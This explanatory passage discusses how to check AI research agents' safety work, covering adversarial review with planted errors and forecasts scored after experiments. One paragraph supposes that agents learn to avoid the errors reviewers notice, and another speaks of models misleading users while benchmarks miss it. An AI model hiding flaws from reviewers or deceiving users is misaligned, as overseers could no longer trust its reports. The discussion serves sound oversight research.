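Reviewers assigned to find fault can examine whether an experiment's design supports its conclusion and whether it measures what it is meant to measure. More data cannot fix flaws in either. Reviewers might notice that a baseline was poorly tuned or that a test gave away its purpose. Other people can then check the objection, regardless of who raised it.

It's harder to know what to conclude when reviewers find nothing. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. Suppose the reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors, along with 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 15 real errors, so about three remain. But if agents have learned to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, the real ones will be harder to find and the estimate will be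 too low.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better review will be enough, because experts may disagree or share blind spots. Breaking a hard question into easier ones can help, but some of the smaller questions still need judgement. Somebody also has to combine the answers without treating related evidence as independent.

### Forecasts scored later

An agent that understands its results should be able to predict new ones. Before an experiment, it can state a probability for each possible outcome, and others can score the forecast afterwards. One common rule for yes-or-no questions squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, an agent can't get a good score by writing persuasively.

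Forecasts of repeated experiments support the sampling link, and forecasts about different situations can also support the construct link. A developer who says that a method makes a model more honest could predict how often the model will mislead users in the next six months of ordinary use. If someone can reliably detect when users have been misled, a failed prediction would suggest that the benchmark doesn't measure honesty in practice.

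Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on research that people completed after the agents' training data ended, to avoid waiting for new results. They also want to test whether agents can forecast events that depend on each other, since combining safety evidence takes the same skill.

An agent's good forecasting record covers only the kinds of events people have been able to score. Nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous model just to check a forecast. An agent that accurately predicts the results of honesty tests may still be wrong about honesty if the tests don't measure it well.
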